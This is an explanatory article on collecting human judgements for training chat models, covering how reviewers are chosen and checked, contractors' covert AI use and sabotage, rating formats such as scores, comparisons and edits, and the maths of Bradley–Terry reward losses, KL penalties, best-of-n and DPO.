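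Contradictory guidelines are harder to deal with, because scores can conflict even on the same day. If one page asks for warmth and another for restrained, professional language, contractors who follow different pages will disagree even though they are all obeying instructions. The company may then mistake a problem in its guidelines for carelessness by its reviewers. It is unclear how often this happens in Project Lily, since the complaint comes from one person and OpenAI may have ways of correcting for it.

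### Choosing the reviewers

A company can also try to hire people who will interpret its instructions the way it does. Applicants for the InstructGPT work took a test, and the paper's appendix describes what OpenAI looked for:

- **Recognising sensitive text.** Applicants marked prompts and responses that could provoke strong negative feelings, for example because they were violent, sexual or political. OpenAI compared these marks with its researchers' own.
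- **Ranking responses.** Applicants ranked several responses to customers' prompts, and OpenAI again compared the results with its researchers' answers.
- **Writing about sensitive subjects.** Applicants wrote demonstrations for prompts that needed tact. The researchers scored these from 1 to 7.
- **Familiarity with different groups.** Applicants said for which topics and cultural groups they felt able to identify sensitive speech.

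OpenAI set soft cutoffs of 75% agreement with the researchers on both the marking and the ranking, and an average of 6 out of 7 on the demonstrations. Applicants rated their own familiarity with different groups, so the final choice was partly subjective. OpenAI included this criterion because it wanted a team that could recognise offensive text about many kinds of people, and the law did not let it hire contractors by their demographic characteristics.

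An applicant could therefore disagree with the researchers on a quarter of the items and still meet the cutoff. But the ranking part tests taste as well as attentiveness. If two responses to the career prompt are both good and the researchers prefer the shorter one, an applicant who likes detail will lose marks. Over many such items, the test favours people whose taste resembles the researchers'. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* acknowledges that the training procedure fits the model to the preferences of a specific group, mostly the contractors and researchers.

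The test probably did not determine the main result, because the second group of contractors had not taken it and still reached much the same verdict on InstructGPT. The two groups may have differed more on sensitive subjects, which made up most of the test but only a small part of what customers asked for.

After contractors passed the test, OpenAI's researchers trained them, wrote detailed instructions for each task and answered questions in a shared chat room, where one answer could settle a case for everybody. This is manageable with about 40 people, but OpenAI's current projects can involve more than ten thousand contractors, according to an internal document described in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026). At that size, the researchers can't know everyone's work, and contractors check other contractors.

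### Checking judgements that have no answer key

A company can check factual work by mixing in items whose answers it already knows. The same method can catch reviewers of chat responses who aren't reading them. If one response answers the question and another is in the wrong language, a reviewer who prefers the one in the wrong language has probably clicked at random. The method works less well on the judgements a company most needs people for, such as choosing between responses that are good in different ways. A reviewer who disagrees with the expected answer in these cases may be careless or may have a different opinion.

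The time a reviewer takes is another imperfect sign of how carefully they worked. A reviewer who grades four long responses in thirty seconds can't have read them properly, but a strict time limit would discourage reviewers from looking things up. WebGPT's reviewers, for instance, needed about ten minutes for each comparison.

In Project Lily, contractors explain their grades in writing, so a second reviewer can check the reasons as well as the grade. Suppose a contractor gives the response with the emojis a 7 and justifies it by praising its restrained style. The second reviewer can see that the explanation doesn't fit the response. If the contractor had just clicked on the better of two responses, there would be no explanation to check.

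Reviewers on OpenAI's projects must not use AI to judge ChatGPT's responses, according to the documents that Cox obtained, and the contractors who check their work also look for signs that they did. These signs include repetitive words, work finished very quickly, and punctuation typical of chatbots, such as frequent em dashes. The checkers are supposed to "judge the overall pattern, not one clue." They may not use AI-detection software, which the guidance describes as unreliable, or use AI themselves, even to correct their grammar or translate their comments.

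It also tells them not to explain to a contractor why they suspect AI, since the contractor could then hide it better. But this makes it hard for someone wrongly suspected to defend themselves. A contractor may simply write repetitively, like em dashes, or have enough experience to finish an easy task quickly. Judging the overall pattern should reduce false suspicions, but the documents don't show how often they still occur.

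These signs are also mostly about writing. A contractor could avoid showing them by asking a chatbot which of four responses is best, copying its scores, and then explaining the scores in their own words at an ordinary pace.

### Contractors who used AI to judge AI

Some contractors break the rule. Cox spoke to three people working on OpenAI projects, who all said they had been told not to use AI. Two said contractors had lost their jobs for using it. One of the three admitted using AI and showed him what they presented as a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. Two of the three worked for Mercor, a company that hires contractors to review material related to ChatGPT. Mercor told Cox that its contracts forbid using language models to complete projects and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so.

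The documents, the letter and Mercor's statement make it fairly certain that contractors have used AI secretly and that companies dismiss people for it, but they don't show how common it is. One contractor told Cox that people use AI "all the time" and that "tons" had been caught in a group of thousands. This may be true, but it is one person's impression. Even an exact count of dismissals would miss people who weren't caught and include any who were wrongly accused. Contractors also post pieces of work on Slack, a workplace messaging service, and ask whether AI wrote them. One contractor said the answer is usually yes, but people are more likely to post work that already looks suspicious.

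Companies dismiss contractors for using chatbots, though they openly use models themselves to write demonstrations and grade responses. A company that assigns a task to a model knows which model did it and can test how well it performs, but when a contractor secretly uses a chatbot, the company records the result as a person's judgement. If the company then uses that judgement to check whether an AI judge agrees with people, it may only be measuring whether two models agree.

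Cox connects the practice with model collapse, the deterioration that can occur when models train on text written by other models. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* points out that his report doesn't show that this has happened at OpenAI. The comparison also fits demonstrations and critiques better than scores, because a demonstration or critique written by a chatbot is text that another model might learn to imitate. A score chosen by a chatbot adds no text, but it can pass on the chatbot's preferences. If the chatbot gives higher scores to long, confident responses, the reward model may learn to do the same, and the company will think that it learned this from people.

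Reviewers may take the shortcut because the work is tedious. The contractor with the termination letter told Cox that they had "felt no joy in the work" and had turned to AI because they needed "a little boost". A Project Lily reviewer quoted by Tom's Hardware called the work there "very rote", even though it paid more than $50 an hour, which Clubic notes is above the usual rate for moderating content or labelling data. Boredom could also affect reviewers who never use AI. Someone grading their fortieth conversation of the day may read the fourth response less carefully than the first. These interviews are too few to show how often this happens, and Cox doesn't say whether the dismissed contractor worked on Project Lily.

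### A contractor who picked the worst response

Cox also interviewed a fourth contractor, who had trained models for various AI companies. The contractor said they either chose at random without paying attention or deliberately chose the worst response, sometimes to sabotage the training. IBTimes Australia quotes them as saying "it does feel like I'm getting paid to make AI worse," though they wondered how much difference their choices made, since hundreds of others were rating responses too.

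A calculation shows why the damage may be small. Suppose careful reviewers would prefer response A to response B 80% of the time. If 5% of all judgements are random, half of those will favour A, so A's share falls to 78.5%. If 5% come from people who deliberately reverse the choice a careful reviewer would make, it falls to 77%. A still wins easily in both cases. If only one reviewer in 300 deliberately reverses their choices, and everyone judges the same number of pairs, A's share falls only to 79.8%.

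A company may ask only one person to judge each prompt, in which case nobody can outvote a saboteur. The reward model can still learn the right preference from similar prompts that careful people judged, but this is harder for rare subjects. If the saboteur is one of three people grading questions about Romanian tax law, a third of the judgements on that subject could be wrong, with few other judgements to offset them.

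Random choices and deliberate sabotage are also easier to hide in some tasks than in others. Picking the worse of two responses takes one click. In Project Lily, a contractor who wanted to reward the worst of four responses would also have to find points in its favour and write a plausible defence of a high score. A bored contractor who chooses at random may not make that effort, but might instead ask a chatbot to write the defence.

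## Scores, comparisons, rankings and edits

The format of the question limits how much of even a careful reviewer's opinion reaches the company. Take two of the previous section's responses to the career prompt, A (with the flattery) and B (with the invented grant). Suppose a reviewer notices both faults and thinks A is better. The table shows what they might record in each format.

| Format | What the reviewer might record | What the company doesn't learn |
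|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down | A up, B down | How good or bad each response is |
| One score each, from 1 to 7 | A 5, B 3 | Which faults lowered the scores |
| Separate scores, from 0 to 4 | Correctness: A 4, B 2 | Faults that have no scale, such as flattery |
| Two-way choice | A | How much better A is, and whether either is good |
| Choice with strength | A is much better | Whether either is good |
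| Ranking | A, then B, then two others | How far apart they are, and whether any is good |
| Edit | A with the flattery removed | How serious the fault was |

### Thumbs and single scores

A thumbs up or down shows only whether a user found a response good enough, and a user who expected little may approve of a response that disappoints someone else. Users can also ignore the buttons, so the ratings may come mostly from people who were unusually pleased or annoyed.

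ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two responses and asks which they prefer. This produces a lot of data cheaply, but *Users as Annotators* (2025) points out that nobody controls its quality. The paper estimates how attentive each user is and filters the choices accordingly. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) looks for signs of preference other than button clicks. Participants chat with one model or see two responses side by side while the researchers track their eyes. Some responses use bullet points to test whether layout alone changes where people look.

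A score lets a reviewer distinguish an adequate response from an excellent one. Scoring also stays manageable when there are many responses. *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) notes that scoring work grows in proportion to the number of responses, while the number of possible pairs grows with the square of that number. A company can also compare scores across prompts, for example by discarding every response that scores below 4, but this only works if a 4 means roughly the same thing to every reviewer.

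### Separate scores for separate qualities

HelpSteer is NVIDIA's series of public datasets of human judgements. For the first one, about 200 contractors scored each response on its own, from 0 to 4, for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. When reviewers give only an overall preference and often prefer longer responses, a reward model may learn to value length itself. Wang and colleagues wanted to prevent this. A separate verbosity score helps the reward model distinguish length from quality.

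The four specific qualities accounted for 73% of the variation in the helpfulness scores. The rest could reflect inconsistent scoring or qualities without a scale, such as tone. More scales would capture more of these qualities but give reviewers more work.

For the second dataset, *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) showed reviewers two responses per prompt instead of four to reduce the mental effort. At least three people scored each response, and each person scored both responses one after the other. This lets reviewers check that a much better response got a much higher score, but it also makes the scores partly comparative.

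Reviewers' early agreement on helpfulness was 0.465 on weighted kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It rose to 0.706 after NVIDIA and its supplier, Scale AI, clarified the guidelines, kept only the three most similar sets of scores for each item, and removed work by people who often disagreed with others. Dropping the items with the largest remaining disagreements raised it to 0.791. The filtering removed about half of the annotations, so the final figure describes only the judgements NVIDIA kept, and two reviewers picked at random would agree less. NVIDIA made several changes together, so it isn't clear how much showing fewer responses helped.

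### Why scores drift

Suppose a lenient reviewer gives a good response a 7 and a poor one a 5, while a strict reviewer gives them a 5 and a 3. They agree on which response is better and by how much, but the lenient reviewer gives the poor response the same score that the strict reviewer gives the good one. If the lenient reviewer grades most of one model's responses, that model will look better than it is. The company could subtract each reviewer's average from their scores, but this is fair only if the reviewers graded a similar mix of responses.

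Scores can also approach the top of a scale as models improve. The average coherence score was 3.30 out of 4 in *HelpSteer* and 3.64 in *HelpSteer2*, which used responses from stronger models. The correlation between coherence and helpfulness fell from 0.63 to 0.50, while the correlation between correctness and helpfulness rose from 0.85 to 0.94. Wang and colleagues suggest that once nearly every response was coherent, helpfulness depended more on accuracy. The two datasets had different prompts and mostly different reviewers, so better models may not explain the whole change.

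Even weak models can get scores near the top of the scale. For *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) asked crowd workers to score responses from Alpaca, a small chat model, from 1 to 7. About 80% of the responses scored above the midpoint, and many got a 7. Reviewers who have given a weak model full marks can't give a better one a higher score. The company can tell reviewers to give 7s less often, but old and new scores would then no longer be comparable, as with any change of guidelines.

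Comparisons avoid both problems. The strict and lenient reviewers would choose the same response, and a reviewer can still choose between two responses that both deserve a 7. But the company can't tell from a comparison whether the winning response was any good. If two responses recommend a dangerous dose of a medicine and the reviewer picks the more polite one, that choice looks the same in the data as a choice between two excellent responses.

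### Choices and their strength

Companies can partly fix this by letting reviewers reject both responses. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had reviewers choose whether one response was slightly better, better or much better than the other, or mark "Neither response is valid". The team left out an option for equally good responses because they wanted reviewers to look for small differences. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) notes that human preference datasets seldom let people choose neither response, since a tie seems to contain no useful information.

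Even without a tie option, reviewers' choices averaged out to roughly no preference in 22% of the samples, and NVIDIA excluded these from training. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, the larger dataset that followed, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) discarded any pair if even one reviewer had used the option to reject both responses as invalid. This prevents the reward model from learning to favour the less bad of two terrible responses, but it doesn't teach the model that both are terrible.

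Asking reviewers how strongly they prefer a response has some of the same problems as asking for scores, since people can disagree about what "much better" means. *HelpSteer3-Preference* has more than 40,000 pairs and over 6,400 reviewers. Scale AI managed the reviewers for general, scientific and coding prompts, and another company, Translated, managed those for prompts in languages other than English. Scale AI's reviewers most often rated one response "better", but Translated's ratings clustered around no difference. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its reviewers, openly or implicitly, to give firmer judgements. Alternatively, the multilingual prompts may have been easier, so the responses were closer in quality. If the first explanation is right, reviewers with the same opinion could choose "better" at one company and "slightly better" at the other.

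The strength of a preference may still show which choices a company can rely on. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared responses to their own past ChatGPT prompts, and ten of them judged some of the same pairs again three days later. They chose the same response in 34 of the 46 cases where they had first called it much better, but in only 17 of the 29 where they had called it slightly better. With so few repeats, this gap could easily be chance. The researchers nevertheless used only the strong preferences to build and test their reward model, which left 291 of the 821 judgements that had passed their quality checks.

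### Ranking several responses

A ranking yields many comparisons, as it did for InstructGPT, but it doesn't record how much better one response is than another. A reviewer may be certain which of nine responses is best and which is worst, but almost indifferent about the order of the middle five. Unless the reviewer marks ties, the data will contain ten comparisons among those five that look as certain as the rest.

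A ranking can also hide a reviewer's uncertainty. Someone judging pairs separately might prefer A to B for its accuracy, B to C for its tone, and C to A for its brevity. No single ranking can fit all three choices, so a reviewer who has to rank the responses must settle the conflict, and the company never sees it. This may not matter if the reviewer settles it thoughtfully, but information is lost if they just choose an arbitrary order.

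Longer responses make ranking harder, because the reviewer has to remember more while deciding. When Wang and colleagues tested their finished models in *HelpSteer*, they asked volunteers to rank only three responses at a time and gave each person 20 prompts, to limit fatigue.

### Editing the better response

An edit combines judging with writing. For Llama 3, which Meta released in 2024, reviewers chose the better response and could then edit it. If the edit is an improvement, the company can rank the edited response above the original winner, and the winner above the loser. It can also use the edited response as a demonstration. With response A, the reviewer could delete the flattery and keep the five ideas, which would show the company what to change as well as which response won.

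In *HelpSteer3*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had different people comment on and edit the responses. Three to five reviewers each wrote 2 to 10 sentences about a response, starting with how helpful it was. Other people then edited the response using the three sets of comments that agreed most. Several reviewers can find different faults, and their written comments let the company check whether the editor addressed those faults.

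Editing suits responses of middling quality. Wang and colleagues left out responses that most reviewers had called perfectly helpful, because there was nothing useful to change, and those most had called not helpful, because they needed rewriting from scratch. The resulting data for training a model to edit contained 14,461 original responses, compared with 81,642 in the data for training a model to write comments.

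Early in the project, editors often ignored the comments and instead changed what they thought was wrong. These bad edits made responses 122 characters shorter on average, whereas good edits of the same responses made them about 32 characters longer. Wang and colleagues suspect editors shortened responses partly because deleting text is easier than writing it.

A model trained on edits with SFT often returned the original response unchanged, although the human editors hadn't done this. A good edit leaves most of the text alone, so the model can predict most of the edited response by copying the original. The few tokens the editor changed make up only a small part of the loss, even though they are the reason for the edit.

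### The same responses in two formats

Scores and comparisons can disagree about which of two responses is better. Bansal and colleagues tested this with 500 pairs of Alpaca's responses. Thirteen crowd workers scored the responses one at a time, and thirteen others compared them in pairs, with the option to call them equal. Four workers judged each item, and the main analysis combined the judgements of three of them. The scores and comparisons matched for only 40.6% of the pairs.

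*Peering Through Preferences* describes the feedback from scores and comparisons as contradictory in about 60% of cases, but in most of those, one format produced a tie and the other a winner. Scores also tie easily when most responses receive a 5, 6 or 7. The two formats gave opposite winners in 14.2% of all pairs, or about a third of the pairs where both produced a winner.

Since different people used each format, some of these conflicts must come from differences between people. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) avoided this by having the same people use both formats. They took 720 items from a public Anthropic dataset, half about helpfulness and half about harmlessness, each with two responses. The reviewers were 33 graduate students, who received an hour of training and deliberately general instructions. The students scored each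 response from 1 to 5. At a different time, with the items in a new order, they chose the better response in each pair and said how much better it was, or chose neither. Two students judged each item.

The table puts the two studies on the same footing by turning scores into winners and ties.

| Judgements compared | Same verdict | Tie in only one | Opposite winners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bansal and colleagues: scores and comparisons by different groups | 41% | 45% | 14% |
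| Dsouza and Kovatchev: scores and comparisons by the same student | 60% | 28% | 12% |
| Dsouza and Kovatchev: two students, both scoring | 54% | 32% | 14% |
| Dsouza and Kovatchev: two students, both comparing | 59% | 22% | 19% |

The last two rows don't support the common belief that comparisons are more reliable than scores. Two students who compared the responses gave the same verdict slightly more often than two who scored them, but they also chose opposite winners more often. Weighted kappa agreement was 0.48 for the scores themselves and 0.43 for choices that included strength of preference.

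Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that the formats may measure different things, or different aspects of the same thing. The correlation between a student's choices, weighted by strength of preference, and the differences between the scores that student gave was only 0.55. The students also disagreed on mostly different items in the two formats.

However, in the second row, students who changed format contradicted themselves less often than two students using the same format contradicted each other. Some of the self-contradictions would probably have occurred without any change of format. The participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* chose the same response only 68% of the time when they repeated a comparison three days later. To isolate the effect of format, researchers would need the same people to score twice and compare twice, and check whether they reversed their judgments more often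 when the format changed than when it stayed the same.

*HelpSteer2-Preference* found a much closer match. Its reviewers scored two responses and then compared them in the same sitting, and the correlation between the difference in helpfulness scores and the final preference was 0.90. This may be partly because reviewers tried to be consistent with the scores they had just given, and partly because NVIDIA averaged the judgements and removed outliers. Even so, reviewers had an overall preference for one response in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness scores. Comparisons can therefore pick up differences too small to show on a five-point scale.

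### Which format suits which purpose

For training a reward model, the choice between scores and comparisons may matter less than whether the comparisons record how strongly reviewers prefer one response. Wang and colleagues trained reward models on both kinds of judgement from *HelpSteer2-Preference* and tested how often each model put the better of two responses first. The model trained on helpfulness scores got 93.0%, the best model trained only on comparisons with strength of preference got 92.7%, and a model trained on the same comparisons without strength got 91.5%. Training on the scores first and then on the comparisons with strength raised the result to 93.7%, so a company that can afford to collect both may benefit from combining them. In the team's early experiments, comparisons worked out from scores gave weaker results, so the company should collect comparisons directly.

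Scores are better for selecting demonstrations, since a company may want to reject every response to a prompt if none is good enough. Separate scores also help developers see what has got worse. If a new model loses to the old one, comparisons alone can't show why, but correctness scores can show whether it has become less accurate.

Reviewers can judge whether a new model is better than an old one by comparing the two models' responses, without using a full rating scale, but the choice of format can affect the result. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's scores and another on its comparisons, then used each to pick the best of 64 responses from Alpaca. When people judged the picks by comparison, using the comparison-trained reward model raised Alpaca's win rate against DaVinci003 by 11.2 points, and using the score-trained one raised it by 5.3. When people gave scores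 instead, the gains were 4.3 and 5.0 points, respectively. The 0.7-point difference is about four of the 553 test prompts, so it doesn't show that training on scores was better. But a developer who had used only scores to evaluate the models would have missed the advantage found by comparison.

There is less evidence about which format is quickest. *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (2025) compared two-way choices and five-point scores with a new format based on mathematics that represents hesitation. It reports that the new format took 15.7% less time than two-way choices and produced higher agreement. But only five people used each format, so a few fast or like-minded reviewers could explain these results.

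A company can have reviewers score responses before comparing them when some faults are unacceptable however good the rest of the response is. In *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026), reviewers first score each response on basic requirements such as safety, correct format and support from the sources, then compare the responses side by side for overall quality. For the career prompt, a reviewer would first give response B a low score for its invented grant, even if they later preferred its tone.

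## From judgements to a training signal

To train a model on reviewers' judgements, the training program must turn them into a loss that it can reduce. For comparisons, the standard loss comes from the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula for ranking items by comparing them in pairs.

### From a preference to a probability

The Bradley–Terry model gives each response a positive number, s, for its strength. When a reviewer compares response w with response l, the probability that they prefer w is w's share of the total strength:

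P(w preferred to l) = s_w / (s_w + s_l)

A response three times as strong as its rival therefore wins three-quarters of the time. A reward model can output any number, including a negative one, so developers set the strength equal to e^r, where r is the reward and e is about 2.718. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by e^(r_w) then gives:

P(w preferred to l) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_w − r_l)) = σ(r_w − r_l)

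σ (sigma) stands for the logistic function, which turns any number into a number between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give each response a probability of 0.5, and a reward difference of 1 gives the higher-reward response a probability of 0.731.

Now let w be the response the reviewer preferred (the winner) and l the other one (the loser). The reward model should have given this choice a high probability, so its loss is:

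loss = −log σ(r_w − r_l)

The logarithm of a probability is 0 when the probability is 1 and falls as the probability gets smaller. The minus sign makes the loss positive, so a smaller loss means a better prediction. Adding the losses for many comparisons is the same as multiplying their probabilities and taking minus the logarithm of the product. The training program minimizes this total to look for rewards that make the reviewers' choices as probable as possible.

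The formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so adding 10 to every reward doesn't change its result. For InstructGPT, OpenAI shifted the rewards so that the contractors' demonstrations averaged 0. One of the reward models in *HelpSteer2-Preference* gave rewards from −33.5 to 2.65 on a set of test responses. Wang and colleagues warn that such a reward can be interpreted only by comparing it with the rewards of other responses to the same prompt.

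The formula also gives each response a single reward, regardless of who is judging. If 70% of reviewers firmly prefer one response and 30% firmly prefer the other, the reward model learns the same gap between the two rewards as it would if every reviewer were undecided and would choose the first response 70% of the time.

### A worked example

Suppose a reviewer scores four new responses to the career prompt on a scale from 1 to 7. A gets a 6, B and C each get a 5, and D gets a 2. This gives five pairs with a winner and one tie, between B and C. Partway through training, the reward model gives A a reward of 2.0, B 1.0, C 0.5 and D −1.0. This example does not describe any laboratory's known practice.

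| Reviewer's preference | Reward difference | Probability given to it | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1.0 | 0.731 | 0.313 |
| A over C | 1.5 | 0.818 | 0.201 |
| A over D | 3.0 | 0.953 | 0.049 |
| B over D | 2.0 | 0.881 | 0.127 |
| C over D | 1.5 | 0.818 | 0.201 |

The mean loss over the five pairs is 0.178. The reward model already scores the winner higher in every pair, but widening the gaps between the scores would still reduce the loss.

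Each pair pulls the winner's reward up and the loser's down with a force of 1 minus the probability in the table. The force is 0.269 for A over B but only 0.047 for A over D, because the model already gives A a 0.953 probability of beating D. Training therefore concentrates on pairs that the model gets wrong or predicts with low confidence. A's reward rises because it won all three of its pairs, and D's falls because it lost all three. B's reward falls slightly because its loss to A pulls harder than its win over D. C's reward stays the same because its loss to A and its win over D cancel out.

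If the training program could move the four rewards directly, one small step might take them to 2.10, 0.97, 0.50 and −1.07, and the mean loss would fall to 0.163. But the program can only adjust the reward model's parameters, which also changes the rewards of other responses. The reward model can therefore learn to grade responses that nobody has judged, but a mistaken judgement can also affect those responses' rewards.

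### Why pairs from one prompt belong together

The five pairs in the table use only four responses, and response A appears in three of the pairs. As described earlier, InstructGPT's reward model overfitted when OpenAI shuffled such pairs into one dataset. With nine responses to a prompt, each response appears in up to eight pairs. A single pass through the shuffled data could therefore train the model on the same response in eight separate updates, making it more likely to memorise that response.

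OpenAI solved this by putting all the pairs from one prompt into the same update and averaging their losses. The reward model no longer overfitted, and it predicted unseen comparisons much better. The averaging also means that a prompt with nine responses counts no more than a prompt with four. The model scores each response once, and the program subtracts the scores to get every pair. Nine responses therefore need only nine passes through the model to cover all 36 pairs, which saves a lot of computing. Each update covered 64 prompts and up to 2,304 comparisons.

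*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a similar method, in which Meta joins the prompt and its two or three ranked responses into a single text, with the responses in random order. Meta found that this made training more efficient without making the reward model less accurate.

### What to do with a tie

The Bradley–Terry formula has no outcome for a tie, so the company has to decide what to do with B and C. Dropping the pair, as OpenAI did with InstructGPT's ties, does little harm here because B and C both lost to A and beat D. The remaining pairs therefore don't train the reward model to score B above C, and the step above even narrowed B's lead. But if B and C were the only responses to the prompt, dropping the tie would remove the prompt from training. The reward model could then still give B a 0.622 probability of being preferred to C, although the reviewer saw no difference.

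The company could instead count the tie as half a win for each response:

loss = −½ log σ(r_B − r_C) − ½ log σ(r_C − r_B)

With the current rewards, the loss on the tie is 0.724. Its gradient, currently 0.122 in size, pushes B's reward down and C's up until the two are equal. The loss is then still log 2, about 0.693, because the formula allows only wins and losses, and the best it can predict for a tie is a 50–50 chance of each. Including the tie raises the mean loss in the example from 0.178 to 0.269, but this doesn't mean that the reward model has got worse.

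Counting a tie as half a win for each response makes sense if the reviewer thought the responses were equally good. If the reviewer marked a tie to save time, counting it this way trains the reward model to ignore a real difference.

### Using the strength of a preference

The basic loss treats A's narrow win over B and its easy win over D as the same kind of event. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta asked reviewers to say whether the better response was significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better, with the last option also covering cases where they were unsure. Meta collected more than 1.4 million comparisons and used the strength of each preference in the loss:

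loss = −log σ(r_w − r_l − m)

The margin m is larger for stronger preferences. The winner's score must now be m higher than the loser's for the formula to give the winner a 50% chance of being preferred. Meta found that the margin made its helpfulness reward model more accurate, especially when the two responses were clearly different.

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang et al.) compares this loss with a new one that leaves the gap unchanged and multiplies the whole loss by m. Here m is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". In the worked example, if A is slightly better than B and much better than D, m is 1 for the first pair and 3 for the second.

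| Version of the loss | A over B, m = 1 | A over D, m = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 0.313 | 0.049 |
| With a margin | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Multiplied by m | 0.313 | 0.146 |

The margin makes the model widen a gap of 3.0 that was already in the right direction. Multiplying by m has the same effect as including the comparison between A and D three times, and doesn't require any particular gap.

A company that has scores can also train the reward model to predict them directly, without comparisons. This is called regression, and the loss is the square of the difference between the predicted score and the actual score. With the current rewards, the mean squared error in the example is 15.3, because the rewards are far below the scores. Adding 4 to every reward changes them to 6.0, 5.0, 4.5 and 3.0 and reduces the error to 0.31, but doesn't change the Bradley–Terry loss. Regression also needs no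 special rule for ties, because the model is trained to predict 5 for both B and C. Its predictions have a fixed meaning, as scores do, but the model also learns any drift in how reviewers use the scale.

As the previous section reported, Wang and colleagues found that scores and comparisons with strength produced about equally good reward models. The comparison-trained model used the loss multiplied by m. With a margin instead, it got 91.5% on RewardBench, a public collection of 2,985 response pairs, no better than with a loss that ignored strength. The gap is small, but it suggests that recording preference strength helps only if the loss uses it well.

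The same reviewers also explained why they preferred a response, but these explanations were less useful for training. A reward model trained to write an explanation before naming the winner scored 88.1%, while one trained only to name the winner scored 90.0%. The dataset had fewer than 7,000 training pairs, so the result might differ with more data.

Other work from 2024 also gives little reason to use more complicated losses. Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 because it helped less as the data grew. *Skywork-Reward* (2024) tried several alternatives to the basic Bradley–Terry loss. Some did slightly better on difficult, safety or reasoning comparisons but worse on ordinary chat, and the basic loss had the best overall balance.

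A reward model is unreliable on pairs that reviewers themselves find hard to rank, whichever version of the loss is used to train it. On held-out comparisons, Meta's helpfulness reward model matched reviewers' choices 80.7% of the time when they had marked one response significantly better, 60.9% when it was slightly better, and 54.7% when the difference was negligible or they were unsure.

### Reward minus a penalty for drift

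To train InstructGPT and Llama 2, OpenAI and Meta both combined the reward with a penalty for drifting from the starting model, as mentioned earlier. Without the smaller additions that each company made, the training program looks for the chat model that maximises:

average reward − β × drift

The drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. To estimate it, the program takes responses from the chat model in training. For each response, it divides the probability that this model gives it by the probability that the starting model does, then takes the logarithm. The average of these logarithms is the estimate. The number β sets the penalty for each unit of drift.

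Suppose a response has 200 tokens and the chat model makes each of them 1.2 times as probable as the starting model did. The logarithm for the whole response is 200 × log 1.2, or about 36.5. With InstructGPT's β of 0.02, the penalty is 0.73, which reduces a reward of 2.0 to 1.27. Meta used a β of 0.01 for its smaller Llama 2 models and 0.005 for the larger ones.

Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It encourages the chat model to keep varying its responses instead of producing only one kind. It also keeps the responses similar to those the reward model was trained on, for which its grades are more reliable.

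This objective has an exact solution, which *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) also uses in its experiments. The best chat model's probability for each response is the starting model's probability times e^(r/β), scaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. The table shows the solution for three values of β when the starting model writes only A, B, C and D, each a quarter of the time.

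| Response | Reward | Starting model | β = 2 | β = 1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 25% | 43% | 61% | 84% |
| B | 1.0 | 25% | 26% | 22% | 11% |
| C | 0.5 | 25% | 21% | 14% | 4% |
| D | −1.0 | 25% | 10% | 3% | 0.2% |

A smaller β lets the chat model concentrate on A. With β at 1, a model that always wrote A would get a reward of 2.0 minus a penalty of 1.386, which leaves 0.614. It would get slightly more, 0.625, by not changing at all, and the solution in the table gets 1.109. The table also shows why small errors in the rewards matter. The reviewer thought B and C were equally good, but with β at 0.5 the chat model writes B almost three times as often as C.

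Real training only approximates this solution from samples, because a chat model can write far more responses than anyone could list.

The reward can also come from more than one reward model. Meta trained one for helpfulness and another for safety, because a response can do well on one and badly on the other. If Meta had marked the prompt as risky or the safety score was below 0.15, the program used the safety score as the reward. Otherwise, it used the helpfulness score.

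### Picking the best of n

A company can also leave the chat model unchanged, generate several responses to each prompt, and use the reward model to pick the best one. WebGPT did this with 64 responses. In the example, the starting model writes A a quarter of the time, but picking the best of four responses would return A 68% of the time.

Researchers can calculate how far picking the best of n responses moves the output from that of the starting model. The usual formula for this difference, the KL divergence, is log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives about 0.6 for the best of 4, 3.2 for the best of 64, and 10 for the best of 60,000. Each doubling of n adds only about 0.7, although it doubles the computation needed to answer.

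To avoid this extra computation for every user, Meta trained the Llama 2 chat model to produce the best responses directly. The largest model wrote several responses to each prompt, the reward model picked the best, and Meta used SFT to train the model to reproduce it, as if it were a demonstration. Meta also trained the smaller models on the largest model's best responses. It used only this method for the first four rounds of RLHF, then followed it with reinforcement learning using PPO in later rounds.

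Up to the third round, Meta trained each new version only on the best responses from the version before it. As a side effect, the third version became worse at writing rhyming poems. In later rounds, Meta included the best responses from all earlier versions, which it says largely fixed the problem.

### DPO, or training on comparisons directly

The solution to the penalised objective can also be turned around. If we know how a chat model's probabilities differ from the starting model's, we can work out which rewards would have produced them:

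r = β log(π(y) / π₀(y)) + β log Z

Here π(y) is the probability that the chat model writes response y, and π₀(y) is the probability that the starting model does. Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. It would be almost impossible to calculate, because it involves every possible response. But the Bradley–Terry loss depends only on the difference between the rewards for two responses to the same prompt, and Z is the same for both, so it cancels out.

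Direct preference optimization (DPO), a method from 2023, puts these implied rewards into the Bradley–Terry loss:

loss = −log σ(β log(π(y_w) / π₀(y_w)) − β log(π(y_l) / π₀(y_l)))

The training program can then adjust the chat model using the reviewers' comparisons, without a separate reward model or new responses to grade. This is the direct route described in the earlier discussion of why reinforcement learning helps.

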